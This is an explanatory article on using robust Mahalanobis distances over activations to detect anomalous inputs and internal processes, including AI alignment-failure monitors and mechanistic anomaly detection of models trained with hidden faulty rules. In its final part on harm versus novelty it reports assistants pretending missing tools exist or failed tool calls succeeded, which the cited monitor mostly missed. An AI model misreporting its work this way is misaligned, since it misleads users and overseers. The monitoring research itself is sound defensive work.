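# Can robust Mahalanobis distances flag anomalous AI activations and outputs?

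## What the Mahalanobis distance measures and how it scores activations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, in units of the cloud's spread. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, and statisticians have long used it to find outliers. Machine-learning researchers now apply the same formula to activations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each input. An input whose activations lie far from those of ordinary inputs may come from a kind of data that was absent from training, or may trigger a process that the network's developers did not intend.

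Computing the distance requires estimates of the data's centre and spread, and a few bad examples can distort both. Robust statistics provides estimates that are less sensitive to such examples. Whether the distance can detect an anomaly is a separate question from whether a robust estimate works better than an ordinary one. A robust estimate will not help if the anomaly does not affect the measured values, and it will help little if the data were already clean.

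### From an input to a point

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, called the token's activation, as Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) explain in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. The vector typically holds several thousand numbers, and models range from 30 layers or fewer to 80 or more. A vector of p numbers is a point in a space with p coordinates. Each layer has its own space, so distances at layers 10 and 20 are not on a common scale.

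A text of N tokens gives N points at each layer, but a detector usually needs one. The simplest choice is the last token. In most chat models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token can reflect the whole text. The common alternative is the average over all tokens, which dilutes a signal that appears in only a few of them. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a toy example of the worst case, in which normal and anomalous sequences have the same average and the distance cannot distinguish them. (Two tokens at −1 and 1 have the same average as two tokens at zero.) But for text that a model writes, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that the average over the generated tokens represents the content better than any single token does.

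An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text or image. Some embeddings come from the model that does the task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied models that summarise or translate. They averaged the final-layer vectors over the source text to get an input embedding, and over the model's summary or translation to get an output embedding. Other embeddings come from a separate model built to produce them. One example is Google's EmbeddingGemma, which Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) describe in *EmbeddingGemma*. It averages the token vectors of a 24-layer network and maps the average to 768 coordinates. Its training places texts with similar meanings near each other. Such a model reads only the finished text, so its embedding does not directly record what happened inside the model that wrote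 it.

For image classifiers, researchers take the vector at the penultimate layer, which is the last layer before the network computes a score for each class. They usually don't have to choose among tokens.

### Location, scatter and distance

Take n ordinary inputs, the reference set, and turn each into a point x with p coordinates. The location μ is the centre of the resulting cloud. The scatter Σ is a p × p matrix with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates everywhere else. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point x is

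d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

With a single coordinate, d is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. With more coordinates, Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to displacement along directions in which the data vary a lot and more weight to displacement along directions in which they hardly vary. Equivalently, d is the ordinary straight-line distance between x and the mean after whitening, a transformation that makes the data's covariance the identity matrix.

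Two coordinates are enough to see the effect. Let μ be (0, 0), let both variances be 1, and let the correlation be 0.9. The determinant of Σ is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and multiplying out the formula gives

d² = (x₁² − 1.8 x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

For the point (2, 2) this is 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2. For (2, −2) it is 15.2 / 0.19 = 80. Both points lie 2.83 from the centre in ordinary distance, and each coordinate is two standard deviations from its mean, so checking one coordinate at a time would treat them alike. The point (2, −2) is unusual because two quantities that nearly always rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions. The data have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal through (2, 2) and only 0.1 along the other diagonal.

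Such correlations also matter in real activations. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted a centre and covariance matrix to token activations from RoBERTa, a language model with 768 coordinates per layer. They then took matched pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences and scored each sentence by summing its token scores. With the full matrix, the unacceptable sentence scored higher in 83.0% of pairs. With the variances but not the covariances, it scored higher in 75.5%. Guessing would give 50%.

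### The link to Gaussian likelihood

The formula has a second reading, as a measure of improbability. A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to p coordinates, has the density

f(x) = (2π)^(−p/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−d²/2),

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The negative logarithm is

−log f(x) = ½ d² + ½ log |Σ| + (p/2) log 2π.

The last two terms are the same for every x, so the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is half of d² plus a constant. Sorting inputs from smallest to largest distance therefore sorts them from most to least likely under the fitted Gaussian. The formula for d² works on any data, but this interpretation holds only as far as a Gaussian describes the activations, which it often does badly.

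If the data are Gaussian and μ and Σ are known, d² follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, set the cutoff at the 97.5th percentile of this distribution, which is 7.38 for p = 2. The point (2, 2) has d² = 4.2, which is below the cutoff, and about 12% of points drawn from the Gaussian would lie farther out. The point (2, −2) has d² = 80, and the Gaussian would produce a point at least that distant about four times in 10¹⁸ draws.

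The cutoff grows with p, because the average of d² under the Gaussian is p. For 768 coordinates, the cutoff on d² is roughly 847. A large raw distance therefore does not by itself indicate an anomaly. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports typical distances of 50 to 100 for chat-model activations, and an ordinary point in a Gaussian with a few thousand coordinates would have a d in that range. Hubert and colleagues caution that the chi-square cutoff often flags too many observations, since it relies on an approximation that holds for large samples. People who apply the distance to neural networks therefore have good reason to set their thresholds by experiment.

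### The basic detector

Most detectors of this kind follow the same procedure, whatever the network.

1. Choose a reference set of examples that count as normal, a layer, and a rule for turning each example into one vector.
2. Run the network on the reference set and estimate μ and Σ from the vectors.
3. Compute d² for each new input.
4. Compute d² for normal examples that played no part in the fit, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 1%, exceeds it.
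5. Flag every new input above the threshold.

The procedure's main advantage is that it needs no examples of anomalies. The first step alone determines what counts as normal. Feng and colleagues used safe conversations as the reference set and took activations from the final hidden layer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used a trusted set of easy questions with correct answers and computed a separate mean and covariance for each layer. Image classifiers often need a variant with one centre per class and a shared Σ, where the score is the distance to the nearest centre.

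Nobody has a rule for picking the layer in advance. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared three models with twelve layers each and found the best results at layer 9 for BERT, 11 for RoBERTa and 6 for XLNet, with a sharp drop at the last layer in all three. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the distances from several intermediate layers instead of choosing one, and reports that in deeper networks this works better than using the last layer alone. Published results from the best of many layers deserve some caution, because a researcher who picks the layer by its performance on the test anomalies has used information that a deployed detector would lack.

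A robust fit changes only step 2. According to *Robust covariance estimation and Mahalanobis distances relevance*, in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, the ordinary covariance estimate is very sensitive to outliers, and so are the distances computed from it. Robust estimates avoid this problem by giving distant observations little or no weight.

### Two ways to grade a detector

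Researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Ren and colleagues took a model that summarises BBC articles and measured how well the distance of the input embedding distinguished other text from those articles. The AUROC was 0.995 for casual chat dialogues and 0.651 for news from CNN and the Daily Mail, which is much more similar to the BBC articles.

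AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including ones that nobody would use. A monitor that checks millions of conversations must raise few false alarms, so recall at a fixed false positive rate is a more useful measure. Feng and colleagues define this recall as P(S(x) > t) on the anomalies, where S(x) is the score and the threshold t is set so that P(S(x) > t) = α on normal data. Here α is the tolerable share of false alarms, which is 1% in their main results.

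A detector can have a high AUROC but low recall at a low false positive rate. For example, if normal scores follow a bell curve and anomalous scores follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations, the AUROC is 0.92, but recall at a 1% false positive rate is only 37%. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, the detector would correctly flag about 370 inputs in a million and falsely flag about 10,000.

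### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A large d² is evidence that the network's activations for an input are unlike its activations for the reference set. Activations can be unusual in this way even when the input is ordinary or the output is good.

Some strange inputs produce ordinary-looking activations. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested sentences that are grammatical but implausible, such as "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime", where a reader expects "defendants" instead of "sheriffs", and found no rise in the score at any layer. On the set of pairs that includes this sentence, the distance computed from RoBERTa's activations did no better than guessing. RoBERTa did have the relevant information, since its own word predictions favoured the sensible word 94% of the time.

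Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures reflect a general problem. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the reference set, but the distance measures only how far its features are from those of the set, so a rare but legitimate example can be far away and a foreign one can be close. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because nothing in the training had required features that separate dogs from cats. Their conclusion that the whole approach is misconceived seems too strong for cases where the activations do differ, but their result shows that a small distance does not prove an input is familiar.

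Conversely, an ordinary-looking input can set off an unusual internal process. Johnston and colleagues built a test of this by training language models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when other names did. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output may look fine even when the process behind it is anomalous. Searching for such processes is called mechanistic anomaly detection.

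Distance scores measure novelty rather than harm. Feng and colleagues combined a distance score with a classifier for unsafe conversations, using a threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate on familiar safe conversations. When they translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the reference set, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the share flagged to 7.6%, so the alarms were due to novelty, and a developer who had checked the new material could prevent most of them this way. The same monitor flagged only 2.7% of conversations in which an assistant pretended that a missing tool existed or that a failed tool call had worked.

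## How robust fitting gives distant observations less weight

If ten measurements of a quantity are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 10 and 10, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is about 4.4. An ordinary fit therefore puts the two tens only 1.8 standard deviations from the centre, even though they are clearly far from the other values. The eight most tightly packed values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, which puts the tens 7.6 standard deviations from the centre.

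The tens pull the mean towards them and inflate the standard deviation, and both effects reduce their distance. Statisticians call this masking. More extreme outliers would be no easier to find. If the two tens were each ten million, the ordinary fit would still put them only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, remark that many people find this hard to believe because they expect an outlier to stick out from the fitted model.

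### How far masking can go

The ten values illustrate a general limit. The derivation below is not from a published source, but it relies only on the formula for d².

Whiten the data so that the clean observations have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance. Let a fraction ε of the reference set form a cluster with the same spread, shifted by a vector v of length D. A fit to the clean data alone would put the cluster's centre at distance D. The ordinary fit to everything gives

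μ = εv and Σ = I + ε(1 − ε)vvᵀ.

The cluster's centre now lies at (1 − ε)v from the fitted mean, and the fitted variance along v is 1 + ε(1 − ε)D² instead of 1. Dividing the squared length by that variance gives

d² = (1 − ε)²D² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)D²).

As D grows, d² approaches (1 − ε)/ε but never exceeds it. The limit is 99 for a cluster that makes up 1% of the reference set, 19 for 5%, 9 for 10% and 4 for 20%. A d² of 4 is a distance of two standard deviations, which is consistent with the ten values above.

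Masking gets worse with more coordinates, because ordinary points also have large distances. With 768 Gaussian coordinates, a normal example's d² has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39. If 5% of the examples form a distant cluster, their separation adds at most 19 to their d². This is about half a standard deviation, so a threshold on d² would miss nearly all of them.

The limit depends on the share of outliers that lie in the same direction. For a single odd example among 10,000, the limit is 9,999, so an ordinary fit can easily expose it. Outliers scattered in many unrelated directions also mask one another much less than a tight group does.

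Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst describe data from Philips Mecoma, a Dutch manufacturer that measured nine characteristics of 677 metal parts for television sets at the start of a new production line. The ordinary distances showed only a few isolated outliers, but distances from a robust fit showed that parts 491 to 565 deviated strongly as a group. Those 75 parts are 11% of the data. If they formed one cluster, their shift could add at most 8 to the ordinary d², which is below the usual cutoff of 19 for nine characteristics.

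### M-estimators

An ordinary fit gives every observation the same weight. Chakraborty, Basu and Ghosh (2024) note in *A Componentwise Estimation Procedure for Multivariate Location and Scatter* that its breakdown point is zero in large samples, meaning that a vanishingly small share of bad observations can move it arbitrarily far. The obvious remedy is to give distant observations less weight. The weights then depend on the distances, which depend on the fit, which in turn depends on the weights, so the weights and the fit must be consistent with each other.

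Maronna (1976), in *Robust M-Estimators of Multivariate Location and Scatter*, turned this requirement into a pair of equations. In the simplified form that Maronna and Yohai (2015) use in *Robust and efficient estimation of multivariate scatter and location*, a single weight function w appears in both:

average of w(dᵢ²)(xᵢ − μ) = 0

average of w(dᵢ²)(xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ = Σ.

The averages run over all n observations, and dᵢ is the distance of observation i, computed with the same μ and Σ that the equations define. The first equation makes μ a weighted mean, and the second makes Σ a weighted covariance. If w is always 1, the solution is the ordinary fit.

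A simple loop solves them.

1. Start from some location and scatter, such as the ordinary fit.
2. Compute d² for every observation.
3. Convert each d² into a weight.
4. Compute the weighted mean and covariance, and go back to step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

For the ten values, using the Student-t weight function described below with three degrees of freedom, the first pass moves the centre from 2 to 1.2 and raises the distance of the 10s to 2.6. After further passes, the centre settles near 0.4 and the distance near 4.4. Each 10 then has a weight of 0.18, compared with about 1.3 for the values 0 and 1. The masking is much weaker but remains, because the 10s still influence the fit.

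### Three ways to set the weights

*Robust regularized covariance matrix estimation* (Yi and Tyler, 2026) sets out the usual weight functions, which differ in how they treat points near the centre and how fast they fall with distance. The Student-t weights come from assuming that the data follow a t-distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but produces extreme values more often. A smaller number of degrees of freedom, ν, makes them more common, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as ν becomes very large. Huber's weights are equal up to a cutoff c and decrease beyond it. The constant b in his formula rescales the result so that it matches the covariance when the data are Gaussian. Tyler's weights are inversely proportional to d² at all distances.

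The table gives the formulas and example values for p = 10, where a typical observation has d² near 10. The Student-t values use ν = 5, and the Huber values use a cutoff that 90% of Gaussian observations fall below.

| Fit | Weight | d² = 1 | d² = 10 | d² = 100 | d² = 1,000 | Ceiling on weight × d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Student-t | (ν + p)/(ν + d²) | 2.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.015 | 15 |
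| Huber | 1/b up to c², then c²/(b d²) | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 16.5 |
| Tyler | p/d² | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 10 |

The last column matters most for robustness. Each observation contributes its weight times (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ to the scatter equation, and that matrix grows in proportion to d². All three robust weights fall as fast as the matrix grows, so the product levels off. A very distant observation therefore has a limited effect on the scatter that does not shrink to zero.

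Tyler's estimator is the extreme member of the family. Ollila, Palomar and Pascal (2020), in *Shrinking the eigenvalues of M-estimators of covariance matrix*, point out that the Student-t weights become Tyler's when ν is zero, and that Huber's approach them as the cutoff shrinks to zero. *On the convergence of Maronna's M-estimators of scatter* (2014) describes Tyler's estimator as the most robust of the M-estimators on these grounds, since a smaller ν corresponds to heavier tails. Tyler's weights give every observation the same total influence, so only its direction from the centre affects the fit. The equation determines Σ only up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking of observations by d but must be fixed before d² can be compared with a chi-square cutoff. Maronna and Yohai fix the scale of their estimators by matching the median of d² to the median of the chi-square distribution,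 and the same correction works here.

All of these estimators need more observations than coordinates. Yi and Tyler expect them to differ little from the ordinary covariance in small samples.

### Why M-estimators break down

Maronna found that no estimator of this type has a breakdown point above 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coordinates. The bound is 33% for two coordinates, 9% for ten and 0.13% for 768. It comes from having to estimate the scatter. According to Maronna and Yohai, an estimate of the location alone, with the scatter known, can withstand up to 50% contamination.

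Tyler (1986), in *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter*, showed that the bound is exact and worked out what causes it. His argument starts by multiplying the scatter equation by Σ⁻¹ and adding up the diagonal, which gives

average of w(dᵢ²)dᵢ² = p.

This condition requires each of the p directions to contribute 1 to the average of w(d²)d², for a total of p. Let K be the ceiling on w(d²)d², the quantity in the last column of the table. If a fraction ε of the data lies very far out in a single direction, those points alone contribute εK in that direction. Once εK exceeds 1, no bounded solution exists, and the fitted variance in that direction grows without limit as the outliers move away. The fit therefore stays bounded only if ε is below 1/K.

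A small K would help, but the theory guarantees a solution only when K is larger than p. If K is close to p, the scatter can collapse when even a small fraction of the data, anything above 1 − p/K, sits exactly at the centre. The best compromise is K = p + 1, where both limits equal 1/(p + 1).

Outliers spread over all directions cause a breakdown only when εK exceeds the whole budget, p, rather than a single unit. With K = 2p, the limits on ε for these outliers and for points at the centre are both 1/2. Tyler therefore attributes the low breakdown point mainly to contamination in a plane through the centre, where "plane" means any subspace with fewer than p dimensions, including a line. He found that such contamination can break the fit even when no bad point is unusually far from the centre or unusually close to it.

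Tyler argues that whether the low bound is a defect depends on whether contamination near a plane is plausible. It seems quite plausible for neural networks, because bad examples with a common cause, such as training texts that all contain the same planted phrase, may well shift the activations in a common direction. Tyler also suggests a way to use the weakness. If the fitted variance in a few directions is enormous compared with the rest, one can look for the outliers along those directions.

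### The minimum covariance determinant

Maronna and Yohai attribute the 1/(p + 1) bound to the requirement that w(d²)d² never decrease as d² grows. This requirement guarantees a single solution, but it also means that distant observations always keep some influence. Estimators that ignore distant observations altogether can do better than this bound, though they have many competing solutions.

The best-known example is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. For a chosen number h between n/2 and n, it finds the subset of h observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The mean of that subset is the location estimate, and its covariance, multiplied by a correction factor, is the scatter estimate. The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the ellipsoid that describes the subset's spread, so the MCD selects the h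 most tightly packed observations.

With one coordinate, the determinant is the variance, and the best subset is always a run of neighbouring values. The ten values contain three runs of length h = 8. The run from −2 to 2 has the smallest variance, 1.7, compared with 12.9 and 20.1 for the other two. The opening example was therefore an MCD fit without the correction factor.

The factor is needed because the tightest observations are less spread out than the whole population. In 10 dimensions with h = 0.75n, the formula in Hubert and colleagues' 2017 review gives a factor of about 1.26. Applying the one-dimensional version to the ten values would lower the distance of the tens from 7.6 to about 5.1.

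**Concentration steps.** An exact search is hopeless for data of any size, since 100 observations have about 2 × 10²³ subsets of size 75. The FAST-MCD algorithm of Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen (1999) relies on a shortcut called a concentration step:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current subset.
2. Use them to compute the distance of all n observations.
3. Make the h closest observations the new subset.

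Rousseeuw and Van Driessen proved that this step never increases the determinant. Repeating it therefore eventually produces a subset that more repetition can't improve, though this may not be the best possible subset.

The fitting procedure can recover from a bad start. In the ten-value example, it might start with only the values 2 and 10, whose mean is 6. The eight values closest to 6 include both tens and have a variance of 20.1. But their mean is 2.9, and the eight values closest to 2.9 are the eight clean ones. The next step therefore lowers the variance to 1.7, and further steps leave it unchanged.

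FAST-MCD tries many starts because a single one can lead to a poor solution. Each start uses p + 1 random observations, since a small random draw is more likely to be free of outliers than a large one. The algorithm applies two concentration steps to each start, then continues only with the 10 results that have the smallest determinants. If 20% of the data are outliers, a start in 10 dimensions is free of them about 9% of the time. In 768 dimensions this would practically never happen, which is one of several reasons to use other methods when p is large. A variant called DetMCD replaces the random starts with six fixed ones, and *RobPy* (2024), a Python package for robust statistics, offers both versions.

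When h is smaller than the number of good observations, the raw MCD ignores some of them, so users nearly always add a reweighting step. They compute d² for every observation from the raw fit, give a weight of 1 to those below the chi-square cutoff from the previous section and 0 to the rest, and refit. This recovers most of the good observations without lowering the breakdown point.

### Choosing h

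Lowering h protects against more contamination but uses less of the data. In large samples, the breakdown point is the smaller of h/n and 1 − h/n. When h is just over half of n, the breakdown point is about 50%, the maximum for any method whose results do not depend on how the coordinates are scaled or rotated.

The price of a small h is lower efficiency, meaning precision on clean Gaussian data relative to the ordinary covariance. An efficiency of 20% means that the robust fit needs five times as many observations to estimate the scatter equally well. Reviews by Hubert and colleagues from 2008 and 2017 give these figures for the scatter in 10 dimensions:

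| h | Breakdown point | Efficiency, raw MCD | Efficiency after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5n | about 50% | 20.5% | 82% |
| 0.75n | about 25% | 45.9% | 88% |

The 2008 review typically uses h = 0.75n. It cites a remark that 10% of outliers is quite common, and it considers a breakdown point of 25% robust enough for most applications. After reweighting, this choice loses little accuracy, but the estimates can be badly wrong if the data contain more outliers than the user assumed. *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, 2026) simulated 2,000 observations with 200 coordinates each, placing 30% of the observations in a tight, distant cluster. With h = 0.75n, the subset has to include some outliers, because only 70% of the data are clean. The average error in the location was 113, against 0.26 for a method that chose h from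 the data. Reweighting did not fix this, because the distances that determined the weights were already wrong. When the outliers instead lay in random directions, reweighting removed them and h = 0.75n worked well. As with M-estimators, a concentrated group did far more harm than the same number of scattered outliers.

Li and Jin choose h by tracking the distance to the nearest observation outside the subset as the subset grows. This distance rises while the subset absorbs normal data. If a separate group of outliers remains outside, the distance peaks just before the group enters, then drops because the outliers inflate the scatter. The rule stops at the first clear peak. In their simulations, which use a fast approximation to the MCD, the rule kept an average of 89% of the data when 10% was bad and 70% when 30% was bad.

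The breakdown point is the fraction of contamination at which an estimator's error can become arbitrarily large, so an estimator with a high breakdown point can still fit poorly. Maronna and Yohai warn that the largest error contamination can cause in the MCD grows quickly with the number of coordinates, p, even below the breakdown point. For 15 or more coordinates, they prefer David Rocke's estimator, which gives more weight to observations at a typical distance than to very close or very distant ones.

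A method can also combine hard selection with soft weights. *ARC* (2026) estimates the state of a system together with the covariance of its errors. It first finds an MCD subset, then refits with smoothly varying weights. The stated reason is that soft weights alone can leave the covariance biased when the outliers form clusters.

### Finding bad reference examples and scoring new inputs

A robust fit can serve two purposes, and experiments on neural networks need to keep them apart.

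One use of robust fitting is to find bad examples inside the reference set. The user fits location and scatter robustly and lists the examples with the largest distances or the smallest weights. Such a list is useful to a developer who suspects tampering with the training data. On a standard data set of 59 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements each, Hubert and colleagues found that robust distances clearly flagged seven wines, while ordinary distances flagged none of them.

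The other purpose is to score new inputs with a fit that the bad examples have not distorted. Here the user may not care which reference examples are bad. In their 2008 review, Hubert and colleagues argue that the two problems are essentially equivalent, since a good robust fit reveals the outliers, and removing the outliers gives a good fit. They start with the fit because finding enough good observations is easier than finding every bad one. (Filtering algorithms, which repeatedly remove suspicious examples and refit, work from the other side.)

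The two uses can give different results because bad reference examples do not mask every new anomaly. In the earlier calculation, where 5% of the reference set lies in a cluster at D = 10, the ordinary fit puts the centre of a new anomaly of the same kind at a distance of 4.0 instead of 10. But if the new anomaly shifts the activations at right angles to the contamination after whitening, the ordinary fit still gives a distance of at least 10, because the contamination has not inflated the variance in that direction. A robust fit therefore helps to detect new anomalies mainly when the reference set already contains similar ones.

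Bad examples can also distort the threshold, which a robust fit does not protect. The basic detector sets its threshold on held-out examples the user believes are normal. If 2% of them are anomalies and have the largest distances, a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal examples will fall near the median of the anomalies' distances, and the detector will miss about half of all such anomalies. A user who expects contamination has to clean the held-out set too, or choose a threshold that does not depend on its most extreme values.

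### When robustness should change nothing

If the reference set is clean, there is no masking for robust fitting to correct. When the data come from a Gaussian, or from any distribution whose density depends only on d, the robust and ordinary estimates of scatter converge to the same matrix apart from a constant factor. That factor does not change the ranking of inputs, so with enough data the two detectors have the same AUROC. They also have the same recall at a fixed false positive rate if the user sets each threshold on held-out normal examples.

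With limited data, the robust fit is usually slightly worse. Li and Jin tested this on 500 clean Gaussian observations with 50 coordinates. By a standard measure, the error in the covariance was 9% higher with h = 0.75n than with their adaptive rule, which keeps nearly all of a clean sample, and 17% higher with h near half of n. The methods also used different scale corrections, which may explain some of the gap.

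Many reference sets for language models are clean by design, including those of Feng and colleagues and of Johnston and colleagues. Robust fitting has little contamination to remove from these sets, so a good result is evidence that the Mahalanobis distance works, but not that robust fitting helped.

A robust fit can still differ from an ordinary one on clean data if the data do not form a single cloud. Hubert and colleagues describe a survey of 132,402 celestial objects with six measurements each. The ordinary distances looked like those of one homogeneous population. The robust distances split the objects into a majority near the centre, mainly stars, and a distant group, mainly galaxies. The astronomers were glad to find the second group, and the galaxies were valid data. A detector using the robust fit would flag almost every new galaxy, even if its user considered galaxies normal.

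## Models whose activations are not Gaussian

The galaxies in the sky survey stood out because the reference set held two groups and the robust fit described only one. Reference sets from image classifiers routinely hold several groups. Training pulls the vectors of each class together and moves the classes apart, so a network that recognises ten kinds of object has roughly ten clusters in its penultimate layer. A single centre fitted to all of them may fall in a region that contains no image's vector.

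Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class c its own mean μ_c. They estimated one shared scatter matrix Σ from the deviations of all training images from their class means. A new image's score is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

score(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

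Lee and colleagues start their case for Gaussian classes from the classifier's last step, which computes w_c·x + b_c for each class and converts the results to probabilities with the softmax function. If each class were Gaussian with mean μ_c and the shared covariance Σ, Bayes' rule would give probabilities of exactly this form, with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c. From this they inferred that the activations "might" be Gaussian. The inference is weak because any factor that all the class densities share cancels in Bayes' rule, so other distributions lead to the same probabilities.

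In a test by Lee and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance still detected anomalies better than the classifier's own top probability. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as anomalies. With a threshold that passed 95% of normal images, the distance flagged 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the top probability. The figure rose to 96.4% when they combined several layers and changed each image slightly to reduce its distance before scoring it. These additions therefore account for much of the method's early reputation.

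### Why the distance can work without Gaussian classes

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) considered it implausible that all classes share one scatter matrix. A softmax classifier compares inner products, so the classes tend to spread out from the origin like spokes. Because each class is stretched in its own direction, a single ellipsoid cannot describe them all.

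To find out what the distance was really using, they split it into principal directions:

d² = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the displacement along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of normal data along it. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 coordinates, the nine directions with the most variance accounted for about 70% of the total. The table shows how well different directions served for recognising the ten classes and for detecting house numbers.

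| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| 1–9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| 10–512 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

Detection relied entirely on the directions that were nearly useless for classification. Normal images barely vary along these directions, so even a modest displacement produces a large yᵢ²/λᵢ. This holds whenever the variance is small, even if the data aren't Gaussian. When Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a single Gaussian to all the images, ignoring their classes, the AUROC was again 0.939.

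### Subtracting a background distance

Low-variance directions are less helpful when the anomalies resemble the normal data. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies. The two datasets show different objects in nearly the same style. The anomalies had larger distances than the normal images only along the 120 or so directions with the most variance. Along the rest, the distances were similar, and the sum of these uninformative terms outweighed the useful ones.

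Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background term:

relative score = min over k of d_k² − d₀².

Here d_k² is the squared distance to class k, and d₀² is the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels. Along a direction where the classes do not differ, the two fits nearly agree, so their terms nearly cancel. In likelihood terms, the score measures how much better the best class explains the input than the single Gaussian does. Ren and colleagues illustrated this with simulated classes and anomalies that differed in only one coordinate. The ordinary distance had an AUROC of 0.831, and the relative distance separated the anomalies from the classes perfectly.

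On the real photographs, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810. Another test used BERT, a language model, to detect requests to a virtual assistant that fell outside its supported categories. Without further training, the gain was larger, from 0.755 to 0.920. But after Ren and colleagues trained BERT on the supported categories, the ordinary distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. They conjecture that this training removes most of the features that normal and anomalous inputs share, which leaves little for the relative distance to subtract.

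The correction also requires classes. With a single unlabelled reference set, d_k² and d₀² come from the same fit, so their difference is always zero. A developer who wants a relative score for unlabelled activations needs a second, broader set as the background.

### Vectors whose lengths vary too much

Detection still works badly with some strong image models, for a reason that neither explanation covers. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined 44 models trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set each threshold to accept 95% of normal images and measured the share of anomalies the detector missed. Image researchers call this share the false positive rate because they count "normal" as the positive result. On NINCO, a set of anomalous images screened to exclude ImageNet objects, the detector missed 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with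 a comparable vision transformer (ViT), although SwinV2-B was the better classifier.

Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths of the vectors. For a Gaussian, the squared length ‖x‖² has mean trace(Σ) + ‖μ‖², and with many coordinates it stays close to that value. For example, with 1,024 independent coordinates of mean zero and variance 1, the length would be 32, give or take about 0.7. Real coordinates are correlated and have unequal variances, so Müller and Hein also drew simulated vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B. The simulated lengths varied little, whereas the real lengths varied far more, both between classes and within them.

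Quantile plots, which compare the distribution of the data with a Gaussian, showed much heavier tails for SwinV2-B but were close to Gaussian for the ViT. Another check measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, as a squared relative deviation averaged over directions. SwinV2-B scored 0.26, which implies a typical departure of about 50%, and the ViT scored 0.05, or about 22%.

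The fix is to divide every vector by its length, x/‖x‖, before estimating the means and Σ, and to do the same to each new input. The table shows the effect on models with similar architectures and on the average of all 44.

| Model | Variance deviation, before → after | NINCO anomalies missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 58.2% → 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 52.5% → 38.8% |
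| ViT-B, "augreg" | 0.05 → 0.05 | 31.3% → 35.7% |
| ViT-B, "augreg2" | 0.14 → 0.07 | 69.8% → 45.9% |
| Average of 44 models | | 53.8% → 42.9% |

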